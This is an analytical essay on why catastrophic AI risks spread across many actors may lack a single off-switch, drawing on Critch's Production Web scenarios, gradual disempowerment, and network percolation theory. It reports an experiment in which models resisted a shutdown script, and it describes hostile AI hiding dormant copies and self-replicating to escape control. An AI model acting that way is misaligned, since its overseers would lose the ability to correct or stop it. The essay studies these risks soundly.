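# Distributed global systems without a central control point: why catastrophic risk may lack a single off-switch

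## What would it mean for a catastrophic risk to have no off-switch?

A company that serves an AI model from its own computers can withdraw it within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the company doing this with two models in June 2026. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no company can withdraw it, because each of them has a working copy.

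Downloadable models are called "open-weight" after their weights, the trained numerical parameters that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Websites that host the files can delete them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, but the report finds no way to recall the copies that people already hold. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can no longer monitor how such a copy is used, revoke access to it, update its safeguards or discontinue it. Anyone who has a copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

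Much of the research on catastrophic risk, meaning events that could kill a large part of humanity or wreck civilisation, has concentrated on identifiable dangers such as asteroids, engineered diseases or a hostile machine. Manheim suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that these scenarios draw more attention than failures arising from many interacting parts because they are simple to understand. Yet a good deal of harm comes from processes that run across many firms, states and computer networks. Criminals build botnets from hijacked computers, factories in many countries made the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, and depositors can start a bank run without an organiser. Stopping one participant in such a process usually leaves the others going.

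### Six conditions

An off-switch is an action, available to an identifiable party, that stops a whole harmful process quickly, keeps it stopped and costs less than the harm it prevents. For such an action to exist, six conditions must hold together:

1. Someone can locate the process and tell which parts of it matter.
2. Someone can reach those parts, physically or over a network.
3. Whoever can reach them has the authority to stop them.
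4. That party can act fast enough.
5. The process does not grow back.
6. Stopping it costs less than letting it run.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines the assumptions behind proposals to simply unplug a dangerous AI system. These proposals assume that operators notice the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a worse hazard. All of this is often true for a model on known hardware, and the paper accepts the ordinary off-switch as practical and effective in that case. Problems arise when the activity extends beyond that hardware, or when other people and machines have already acted on the model's output.

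Stopping a system quickly takes more than fast machinery, because people normally have to detect a problem, understand it and decide what to do before they intervene. These stages can overlap, and an automatic limit can trip on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. A late stop prevents further damage but doesn't undo earlier damage.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to an AI emergency into two stages. Containment stops the incident by cutting off the infrastructure it depends on, such as data centres, networks or power. Neutralisation then removes the threat itself. If the authorities lift containment too early, the threat may regrow, because they restore the conditions in which it began and a hostile AI system might by then have left dormant copies on scattered devices. Regrowth can also happen without a hostile actor. If police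 close an illegal factory but demand for its product persists, another factory may open.

Whether an attempt to stop the process meets the cost condition depends on the other five conditions. Let *H* be the expected harm from letting the process run, *K* the cost of trying to stop it, and *p* the probability that the stop works and lasts. If a failed attempt prevents nothing, the attempt is worthwhile only when *K* < *p* × *H*. A shutdown that costs $1 trillion and has a one-in-ten chance of working and lasting is therefore worthwhile only if the expected harm exceeds $10 trillion. Weakness in any of the other five conditions lowers *p*, and so lowers the most anyone should be willing to pay. If the harm is human extinction, almost any *K* satisfies the inequality in theory, and the dispute becomes how likely extinction is.

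### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that a risk has no off-switch may be making a technical claim, an institutional one or a practical one.

The technical claim is that the system has no single part whose removal would stop it. This depends on how the components rely on one another, so an engineer could refute the claim by finding one component the system cannot run without, regardless of who is legally allowed to touch it.

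The institutional claim is that nobody has authority over the whole. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) point out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that legislatures, agencies and courts within a country can impose rules on competitors who accept them only grudgingly. Countries have no comparable body above them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general predicament the "semi-anarchic default condition", a term Manheim adopts. It means, roughly, a world with weak global governance and only a limited ability to police dangerous acts before they happen. A treaty could change this institutional situation without anyone altering a machine.

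An off-switch may also exist and have a lawful owner, yet be intolerable to use. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but finds intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, staff who can still do the work themselves and rehearsed transitions would make the system easier to stop.

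These claims call for very different remedies. Spare capacity does not help with a process that nobody has authority over, and a treaty cannot create a component to switch off. The most common mistake is to assume that if nobody runs a system, nobody can stop it. Whether that follows depends on how the system's parts connect.

### Centralised, decentralised and distributed networks

The usual terms for this come from Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation then working for the US Air Force. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), Baran asked how several hundred stations could keep communicating after an enemy attack. A centralised network is a star in which every station connects to one hub, so an enemy who destroys the hub cuts off every station. A decentralised network joins several smaller stars. It does not always rely on a single hub, but the loss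 of a few hubs can still destroy communication. In a distributed network, the stations connect to their neighbours in a mesh with no hubs.

Baran tested the mesh on a model of 324 stations in an 18-by-18 grid. He measured success by the share of stations that survived an attack and stayed connected to the largest surviving group. With about three times the minimum number of links, very heavy attacks caused little loss beyond the stations they destroyed. Past a certain level of attack, the network deteriorated rapidly.

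Baran used "decentralised" to describe how a network is wired. In arguments about governance, the word more often means that many parties run the parts of a system and none of them commands the rest. A system can be decentralised in either sense without being decentralised in the other. For example, one military command could have owned Baran's whole mesh and ordered every station to close down, even though no single station was indispensable.

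Farming, by contrast, has many independent owners, but modern farms, as Manheim describes them, need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers that process their data and may hold their stock records. If the servers failed, separately owned farms could lose their computer-controlled irrigation at the same time. The servers are a chokepoint, a part that a system depends on and cannot quickly replace. A chokepoint need not be a control point, a place from which one party can direct or stop the whole system, but its owner can sometimes turn it into one by threatening to withhold it. Decentralised ownership is therefore poor evidence that no off-switch exists.

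Manheim considers a system that needs all of its *N* components, where component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ. The system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ), which is about 18 per cent for twenty components with a 1 per cent failure rate each. Needing many parts makes a system easy to stop, but a process that needs only one of several substitutes stops only if all of them fail. The probability of that is ∏*F*ᵢ. If an authority has an independent 90 per cent chance of closing each of three interchangeable suppliers, the process still survives about 27 per cent of the time.

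Even so, a distributed process can be stopped. Baran's mesh broke when the attack was heavy enough. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a distributed network of AI systems is not inherently uncontrollable, because isolation boundaries, monitoring and coordinated shutdown procedures can preserve the ability to intervene. The defensible claim is only that some catastrophic risks may lack a *single* off-switch. Many parties acting together may still stop a process that none of them could stop alone. A process without an off-switch can also acquire one later if its participants all come to rely on the same supplier.

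### Headless processes, structural risk and loss of control

Anthropologists call societies that keep order without a chief or a government "acephalous", literally "headless". The Nuer of what is now South Sudan are the textbook case. By extension, an acephalous process works without a leader or central authority. The word describes only the absence of command, so an acephalous process may well run through a chokepoint.

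Structural risk arises from the incentives and relations among actors rather than from one actor's malice or one device's failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the idea because discussion of AI had settled into two categories, misuse and accident, which both focus on an individual who could have significantly reduced the danger by behaving better. When a risk is structural, changing any one agent's behaviour leaves it about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking schedules pushed states towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still argue about how much the railways contributed to the war.

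A risk with a structural cause can still have an off-switch, as another of their examples shows. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned those brakes off. They feared that an over-sensitive braking system would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Competition shaped the decision, but Uber alone could have turned the brakes back on or taken its cars off the road. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that structural risk has vague boundaries if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important. Calling a risk structural gives a reason to look beyond the last person in the causal chain, but it does not establish whether anyone can stop the process.

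Loss of control, a term specific to AI, means that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system's consequential behaviour, though writers disagree about how much the term covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight, and distinguishes it from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. Gruetzemacher plans for both, calling them "adversarial" and "accidental", and counts groups of AI systems that interact too fast for humans to supervise as accidental. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition best fits processes without a central control point, because people can lose that ability without a machine or anyone else taking over.

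### When every component obeys

Researchers have separately studied whether an individual AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, would let people turn it off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) traces the question to Nate Soares and colleagues, who in 2015 described agents that would tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or switch them off. Elliott Thornley later defined the problem more narrowly as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

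There is some evidence that AI models may resist being switched off. In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how they should shut themselves down. Thorstad thinks the results only weakly support fears of catastrophe, partly because nothing in the task could have caused significant harm.

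Thornley's conditions concern one agent and one button. Even if engineers solved this problem completely and every agent stopped the moment its owner asked, a process running through ten thousand agents with ten thousand owners could continue because nobody was in a position to press every button. This could happen without any agent misbehaving. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that would not spread misinformation individually but together generate a cascade that amplifies a false belief. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), most research on AI safety still deals with the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system. The two problems could also occur together if an agent that resisted shutdown copied itself onto many owners' machines.

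An accidental process is in one respect easier to stop than an adversary. Gruetzemacher argues that an adversary adapts to each countermeasure, whereas an accidental process stops once somebody breaks the coupling between its parts. For accidental cases he therefore recommends circuit-breakers, automatic interventions that engineers set up in advance, like trading halts in stock markets. But a circuit-breaker gives participants no reason to stay disconnected. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same outcome whichever participants carry out its steps. An owner who switches off an agent in the middle of such a process may do little more than make room for a competitor's agent.

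## How can a harmful process continue when nobody is in charge of it?

Critch's example of a robust agent-agnostic process is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who does what. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route and the people behind tend to follow, but the walkers change places, and the group arrives whoever is leading.

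In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch points out that when a group is walking to a restaurant, talking the whole group out of going is sometimes easier than detaching one person. He thinks some dangerous processes involving AI may work the same way. In such a process, shutting down a particular company or AI system would not avert the outcome, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate.

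Critch expects a control loop behind any robust process, a mechanism that corrects departures from the process's course, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room cools. Among the walkers, the loop that brings a straggler back might be each person's wish to eat with the others. In a market, the loop is competition. A firm that produces more slowly than its rivals loses customers and investors to them, so output recovers after any one firm drops out. Someone who identifies the loop can predict roughly where the process is heading without knowing who will take each step. Some of these loops are useful. Critch's example is "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations with very few accidents because their routines keep working as staff come and go.

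### The Production Web

Critch's main illustration is a story called "The Production Web". It begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies use it to build management assistants, which analyze a company's cash flow and communications to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can supervise their staff directly. Companies that refuse to automate their decisions begin to fall behind.

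The most automated companies close deals faster and start to trade mainly with one another. Those in materials, construction and utilities, together with new manufacturers that use robots to build almost anything, form a network that can run without input from any company outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous severance pay. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Banks are too slow for these companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would have used to track them. The courts are little help, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices.

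Eventually people realise that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then tells the story again with different participants taking different steps.

| Version | Which jobs go first | What banks and governments do |
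|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies, and governments lose track of them. |
| 1b | Engineering; a management tool comes later | The same as in 1a. |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate to keep up. Governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries follow or lose influence. |

In every version, companies hand over more decisions because their rivals are doing so, human control declines, and humanity dies out. In version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the network down, but the governments find no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. A fourth version, 1d, replaces the companies' management software with automated organisations that make deals in a digital currency, and they reach the same point within about two years.

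Machines can also replace people in such a process without changing the outcome. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if they detect an attack. In one version, the detection system retaliates automatically. In the other, human officers monitor the system under public instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions because the mutual threats drive the war and the officers only carry them out. More reliable detectors would make war less likely but would not remove the threats.

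These stories explain an idea but do not test it. Critch wrote all the variants, so their similar endings are not evidence that real economies would end up the same way. A reviewer commenting on Critch's post considered it one of the most important ever written on the subject but found some of its assumptions unconvincing. Critch assumes that a large part of the economy always takes the most efficient option, but real companies, particularly big ones, can stay inefficient for a long time, and their customers may object to what they do.

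### Ten firms

Competition can keep every participant in an activity that all of them would like to stop. Suppose ten firms each decide whether to continue some activity. A firm that continues gains 3 but causes a loss of 1 to every firm, including itself. If *k* firms continue, each of them ends up with 3 − *k*, and each firm that has stopped ends up with −*k*.

When all ten firms continue, each gains 3 but bears a cost of 1 from every firm, including itself, so it ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. If all ten stopped, each would get 0. But a firm that stops alone gets −9, because it gives up its gain of 3 and avoids only the cost of 1 that it imposed on itself. Whatever the other nine do, each firm is 2 better off continuing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

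Suppose an authority closes one firm. The other nine now get −6 each, and any of them that stopped alone would get −8, so they have the same incentive to continue as before. The closure removes a cost of 1 for everybody, but only until a newcomer replaces the closed firm.

A charge above 2 on continuing, by contrast, makes stopping the better choice for all ten firms at once, and for any newcomer. If they all stop, nobody pays it. But the authority must be able to charge every firm. If it can charge only nine, those nine stop and get −1 each, while the tenth continues and gets 2.

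Critch distinguishes two kinds of intervention. One changes the conditions that all participants face, as the charge does in this example. The other changes what the participants care about. A firm that counted another firm's loss as a quarter as bad as its own would stop, because its gain of 3 would be smaller than a total cost of 1 + 9 × ¼ = 3.25. But it would earn 3 less than any rival that ignored such losses, and might not last long against them. Critch considers the two approaches complementary and thinks both are probably necessary.

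In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) suggests mapping how AI agents interact and modelling threats across the whole group to address harms that nobody can trace to a single agent.

### Would loyal AI systems let this happen?

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (roughly, making AI systems do what their owners or developers want), objected to the Production Web in the comments on Critch's post. He agreed that competition would push firms to automate, trade with one another and invest as efficiently as possible. But he argued that a firm whose AI served its shareholders would do the same, then use the proceeds for whatever the shareholders wanted. Competition might determine how much the machines invest, but not what society does with the returns. He asked at what point the owners would lose those returns, and why an AI chief executive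 that saw disaster coming would not explain it to the board and help arrange an agreement with other firms. He suspected that the story contained a hidden but ordinary alignment failure, in which the AI systems had never really been working for their owners.

Critch replied with a more detailed account of one company. At first the board meets its AI chief executive regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, and rivals that hold fewer of them pull ahead, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting the board. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, and the board tells it to carry on. Every board would like the others to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. Each company becomes less answerable to people as its AI obeys a series of instructions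 from the board.

To Christiano, an AI that keeps the board content from one decision to the next while moving further and further from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He warned against treating almost perfect alignment as perfect, because a system that acts correctly 99.99 per cent of the time is practically certain to go wrong at least once in a million decisions.

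They also disagreed about how much firms would gain by neglecting people. Christiano thought that looking after people would cost a firm so little that competitors who didn't would gain ground extremely slowly. In his example, people save 99 per cent of their income on average and one person saves 95 per cent. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is closer to a third, which supports his argument.) Critch thought the advantage could be much larger early on, when a company that drops its human checks can act much faster than one that keeps them.

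Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that governments would fail to intervene. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for about two-fifths of the world economy, and AI and computing are even more concentrated. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, these governments would learn of the danger, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. Critch's personal judgement was still that the chance of a race to the bottom ending in human extinction this century was 10 per cent or more, while the chance of a takeover by a single system was about 3 per cent at most.

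In the ten-firm example, no firm has a disloyal AI. An adviser that served one firm perfectly, but could not influence the others, would recommend continuing, and all ten owners would end up with −7. Critch is therefore right that loyal systems can produce a result that every owner dislikes. But those owners lose because the firms impose costs on one another. In the Production Web, owners also seem to lose control of the proceeds, and Critch never fully explains how that happens while the machines remain loyal.

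Bargaining is also more promising than the single-round calculation suggests. Four firms that bound themselves to stop would get −6 each instead of −7, even if the other six carried on. The agreement would have to be binding, because any one of the four could raise its payoff to −4 by breaking away. If the firms face the same choice repeatedly and can watch each other, the threat that the others will resume may be enough. Once all ten have stopped, a firm that resumes gains 2 in that round, but it gets −7 in every later round if the rest resume in response. Secrecy or a steady supply of newcomers would weaken such a bargain.

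Christiano's objection therefore shows that competition among loyal AI systems is not enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. The owners and their governments must also fail for years to reach an agreement, even with capable advisers urging them to agree. Whether they would fail is still in dispute. Critch accepted another commenter's summary that a large improvement in either alignment or coordination would make the story implausible. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "aligned" means. The rest depends on how much speed or profit a company gains by dropping human oversight, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

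### Institutions that need people

Christiano's question about the owners has a possible answer in which no AI system disobeys. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, cultures and states currently serve people tolerably well. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The authors think the institutions' dependence on people to function matters more, though it is less visible. If AI systems come to do the work more cheaply, institutions will lose much of their reason to keep people healthy, educated and content.

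In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and the share that goes to labour has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If machines did that work, wages would no longer connect what companies make to what people want. This might be hard to see coming, because in a simplified model adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Firms and workers might also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to acquire, which would speed up the change.

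States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue need them less. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. Even a dictator needs police who will carry out orders, and human officers sometimes refuse, whereas an automated force might not. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect, which would remove revolution as a last resort.

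The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat material could keep such an ideology going without many human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023, as a small precedent. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the resulting text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was slight, but the pattern spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

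These institutions can correct one another, since governments regulate companies and voters replace governments, but the authors argue that influence can just as easily run the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to shape public policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one place can also create a weakness in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from a tax on AI companies. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depends on their taxes, which gives it more power over them.

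Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less of what happens. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure food, land or energy because machines can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues believe that absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction. Critch is more pessimistic about this than he was in the 2021 exchange. In a 2024 essay that they quote, he gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

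Kulveit and colleagues doubt that property would be enough to protect people, even if they could live on shares in AI companies after their wages had gone. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. The comparison is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment, because many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations after losing their political dominance.

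Handing decisions to AI may not be a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, objects that people are often selfish and incompetent, so an AI that shared their aims might increase their effective control over events. It also raises the possibility that people could deal with these problems as they emerge. The danger of a violent takeover, by contrast, might become apparent only when it was too late to respond.

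According to Sienicki and Sienicki, disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. Figures for automation or labour's share of income are relevant only to the loss of influence. The case for permanence rests mainly on the automated police and army, because a population that can still remove its government can in principle reverse the other changes.

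Some of the drift could begin before machines replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, suggests that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams outperform people working alone, but their work expresses different values, important work could move away from human values while humans are still doing part of it. This is a conjecture about how the process might start, but the process would have the same control loop as the Production Web, because anyone who declined to work in such a team would lose business to those who accepted.

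### Many small disruptions and a trigger

Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work very well while neglecting people, whereas Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes institutions that break down. She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause extinction or a permanent collapse. In the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until it collapses after an event that a healthier society would have survived.

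Her illustration, set in 2040, is the "perfect storm MISTER" scenario, an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals hijack household devices to build botnets. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs run separate financial systems. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments facing crises at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

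Preventing the blackout, the visible cause, would not have made this world safe, because a financial crash or an epidemic might have set off the same sequence. Unlike in the Production Web, where competition drives everything, the harm here comes from several sources that aggravate one another, so stopping any one of them would not stop the others.

In an invented example, a society starts with 100 points of resilience and collapses when a shock is at least as large as the points it has left. Disruptions remove 6 points a year and repairs restore 4. The society would survive a shock of 40 at the start, but the same shock would make it collapse after thirty years, when only 40 points remain. If repairs restored 6 points a year, the society would always survive that shock. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on repairs falling behind damage for a long time.

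Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but most of those economies and supply chains recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and calls for simulations to refine the hypothesis.

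### Would people let it happen?

In both accounts the public does surprisingly little, which is the philosopher Petr Jedlička's main complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He accuses Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, leave out serious social conflict, and assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere.

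Jedlička wants forecasters to specify the social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is interpretation, in which people respond to what they believe about AI, just as depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of a future technology can therefore change its development before it exists. When such anticipation is strong enough to redirect the development or governance of AI, he calls the result a "social singularity".

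Beliefs can also lead to organised resistance. Jedlička's examples run from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, to American screenwriters who demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. He expects that people who feel AI limiting their freedom may rebel against it, while others become attached to AI companions and defend them. Political institutions would produce further differences, since the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what the public hears about it. Early choices may then be hard to undo, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled the track width for its railways.

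His criticism about feedback goes too far. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries. In her account, citizens resist surveillance, and their governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss elections, strikes, regulation and revolution, and say intervention is still possible. Both accounts include resistance, but their pessimism depends on it being too weak to stop the harm. Kasirzadeh gives little reason to expect this, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that the automation that provokes resistance also takes away the resisters' leverage.

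The history Jedlička cites does not refute that argument. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and Britain continued to industrialise. More importantly, employers in the 1810s still needed large numbers of workers and film studios in 2023 still needed writers, so neither case is evidence of what a protest can achieve once employers no longer need the protesters.

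He is more convincing when he questions whether disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. A large country that kept people in its economy and its army would have a realistic way to recover, at least for its own citizens. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this and fear that such countries would fall behind, so that the strongest economies would be the ones whose people had the least influence. The strict regulators in version 1c of the Production Web also fall behind. How far behind such countries would fall depends on what it costs to keep people involved, which Critch and Christiano disagreed about.

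Conflict does not guarantee a better outcome either. Jedlička accepts that a government could crush a revolt and entrench the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario also includes riots. Jedlička's critique succeeds against the idea of a smooth, uniform and unopposed decline, but it does not show that a decline with setbacks and local exceptions is unlikely. He also says that his framework is not a complete predictive model.

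A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so resistance to automation is most effective early, while institutions still rely on human work. But if wages rise at first, as in the model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt, many people will have little reason to resist when they have the most power to do so.

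## When does removing parts of a network stop it?

Network theory studies how many parts of a network someone must remove, and which ones, before the rest stop working together. A strike is one case of this problem. The answer depends less on the number of parts than on how evenly the links are spread among them.

### The giant component

A network consists of nodes, such as computers, banks or people, and links that join pairs of them. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Two nodes belong to the same connected component if a chain of links joins them. Many large networks have one component that contains a substantial share of all the nodes, which network theorists call the giant component. They usually count a network as broken once it no longer has a giant component.

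This test suits only processes whose parts need to exchange something, such as payments or instructions. Copies of an open-weight AI model on ten thousand computers can each work alone, so they would all keep running if somebody cut every cable between them.

Molloy and Reed (1995), in *A Critical Point for Random Graphs with a Given Degree Sequence*, proved a condition for a giant component in a network whose links join nodes at random. In the form later researchers use, the condition is that the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree exceeds 2.

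To see why, we can follow a randomly chosen link to the node at its end. We are a hundred times as likely to reach a given node with 300 links as one with 3, because a hundred times as many links lead to it. With this bias, the average degree of the node we reach is exactly the ratio in the condition, which we can call *k*. One of that node's links is the one we just followed, so on average *k* − 1 links lead onward. If *k* − 1 is greater than 1, each step opens more than one new path on average, and a search that follows every onward link can spread through much of the network. If it is less than 1, the search soon dies out.

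Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), reached the same condition by a different route and used it to calculate how much random damage a network can take. If a random fraction *f* of the nodes disappears, each onward link has a probability of 1 − *f* of leading to a node that is still there. The average number of onward nodes falls to (1 − *f*)(*k* − 1), and the giant component vanishes when this number reaches 1. The threshold is therefore

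*f* = 1 − 1/(*k* − 1),

where *k* is the ratio in the intact network. If every node has six links, for example, *k* is 6 and the network survives until 80 per cent of its nodes have gone.

### A hundred hubs

Suppose a network of 10,000 nodes has 9,900 ordinary nodes with 3 links each and 100 hubs with 300 links each, all linked at random. The hubs hold 30,000 of the network's 59,700 link ends. The mean degree is 5.97, almost the same as in the network where every node has six links. But the mean squared degree is about 909, so *k* is about 152. Random removal would have to remove 1 − 1/151, or about 99.3 per cent, of the nodes to break this network.

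Removing the 100 hubs, only 1 per cent of the nodes, is just enough because it also removes links from the other nodes. Slightly over half of all link ends belong to hubs, so a link from an ordinary node has only a 49.75 per cent chance of leading to another ordinary node. Each surviving link leads to a node that originally had two other links, and on average 2 × 0.4975 = 0.995 of these still lead to another node, just below the threshold of 1.

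Removing all hundred hubs only narrowly eliminates the giant component. Hatami and Molloy proved that in a network of *n* nodes very close to the threshold, the largest piece still has a size of the order of *n* to the power ⅔. For 9,900 nodes that means a few hundred, which matters if the pieces can do harm on their own. The attacker also has to find nearly all the hubs. If ten of the hundred are missed, each path leads on average to about 16 further nodes, which is easily enough to sustain the giant component.

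The hubs therefore make this network harder to break by random removal than one where everyone has six links, but far easier to break by deliberate attack. If everyone has six links, an attacker who chose targets by their number of links would do no better than chance.

### Random failure and targeted attack

Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), tested this difference on two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every pair of nodes was equally likely to be linked, so most nodes had similar degrees. They grew the other by adding nodes one at a time, each more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This rule, called preferential attachment, produces a "scale-free" network, in which the number of nodes with a given degree falls as a power of that degree, so most nodes have a few links and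 a small number have very many.

The researchers then removed nodes either at random, to imitate breakdowns, or in order from most links to fewest, to imitate an attack. Removing 5 per cent of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not change the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes, but removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it.

They repeated the test on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, each standing for a separately run network, and on a sample of 325,729 web pages. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, adds results for food webs, whose nodes are species.

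| Network | Share removed at random before it breaks up | Share removed in order of degree before it breaks up |
|---|---|---|
| Model with similar degrees | 28% | 28% |
| Scale-free model | No clear threshold | 18% |
| Internet map | Survives high rates of removal | 3% |
| Web pages | Survives high rates of removal | 6.7% |
| Food webs | About 95% | About 20% |

The table's 28 per cent threshold for random removal looks wrong for a network whose links are placed at random, with an average of four per node. For that network *k* is 5, so the formula gives 75 per cent. The contrast between breakdowns and attacks in the scale-free networks does not depend on this figure.

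Cohen and colleagues explained why scale-free networks tolerate so much random damage. If the number of nodes with degree *d* falls as *d* to the power −3 or more slowly, the largest hubs grow with the network. This increases *k*, and the threshold approaches 100 per cent. For the internet, they assumed an exponent of about 2.5 and over a million nodes, which gave a threshold above 99 per cent. In simulated networks with an exponent of 3.5, where hubs are scarcer, the giant component collapsed after random removal of about half the nodes.

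A network that stays connected after such losses is still much smaller. If 95 per cent of its nodes are removed, the rest may still be able to reach one another but do only a twentieth of the damage. For many harmful processes, that reduction would be a success.

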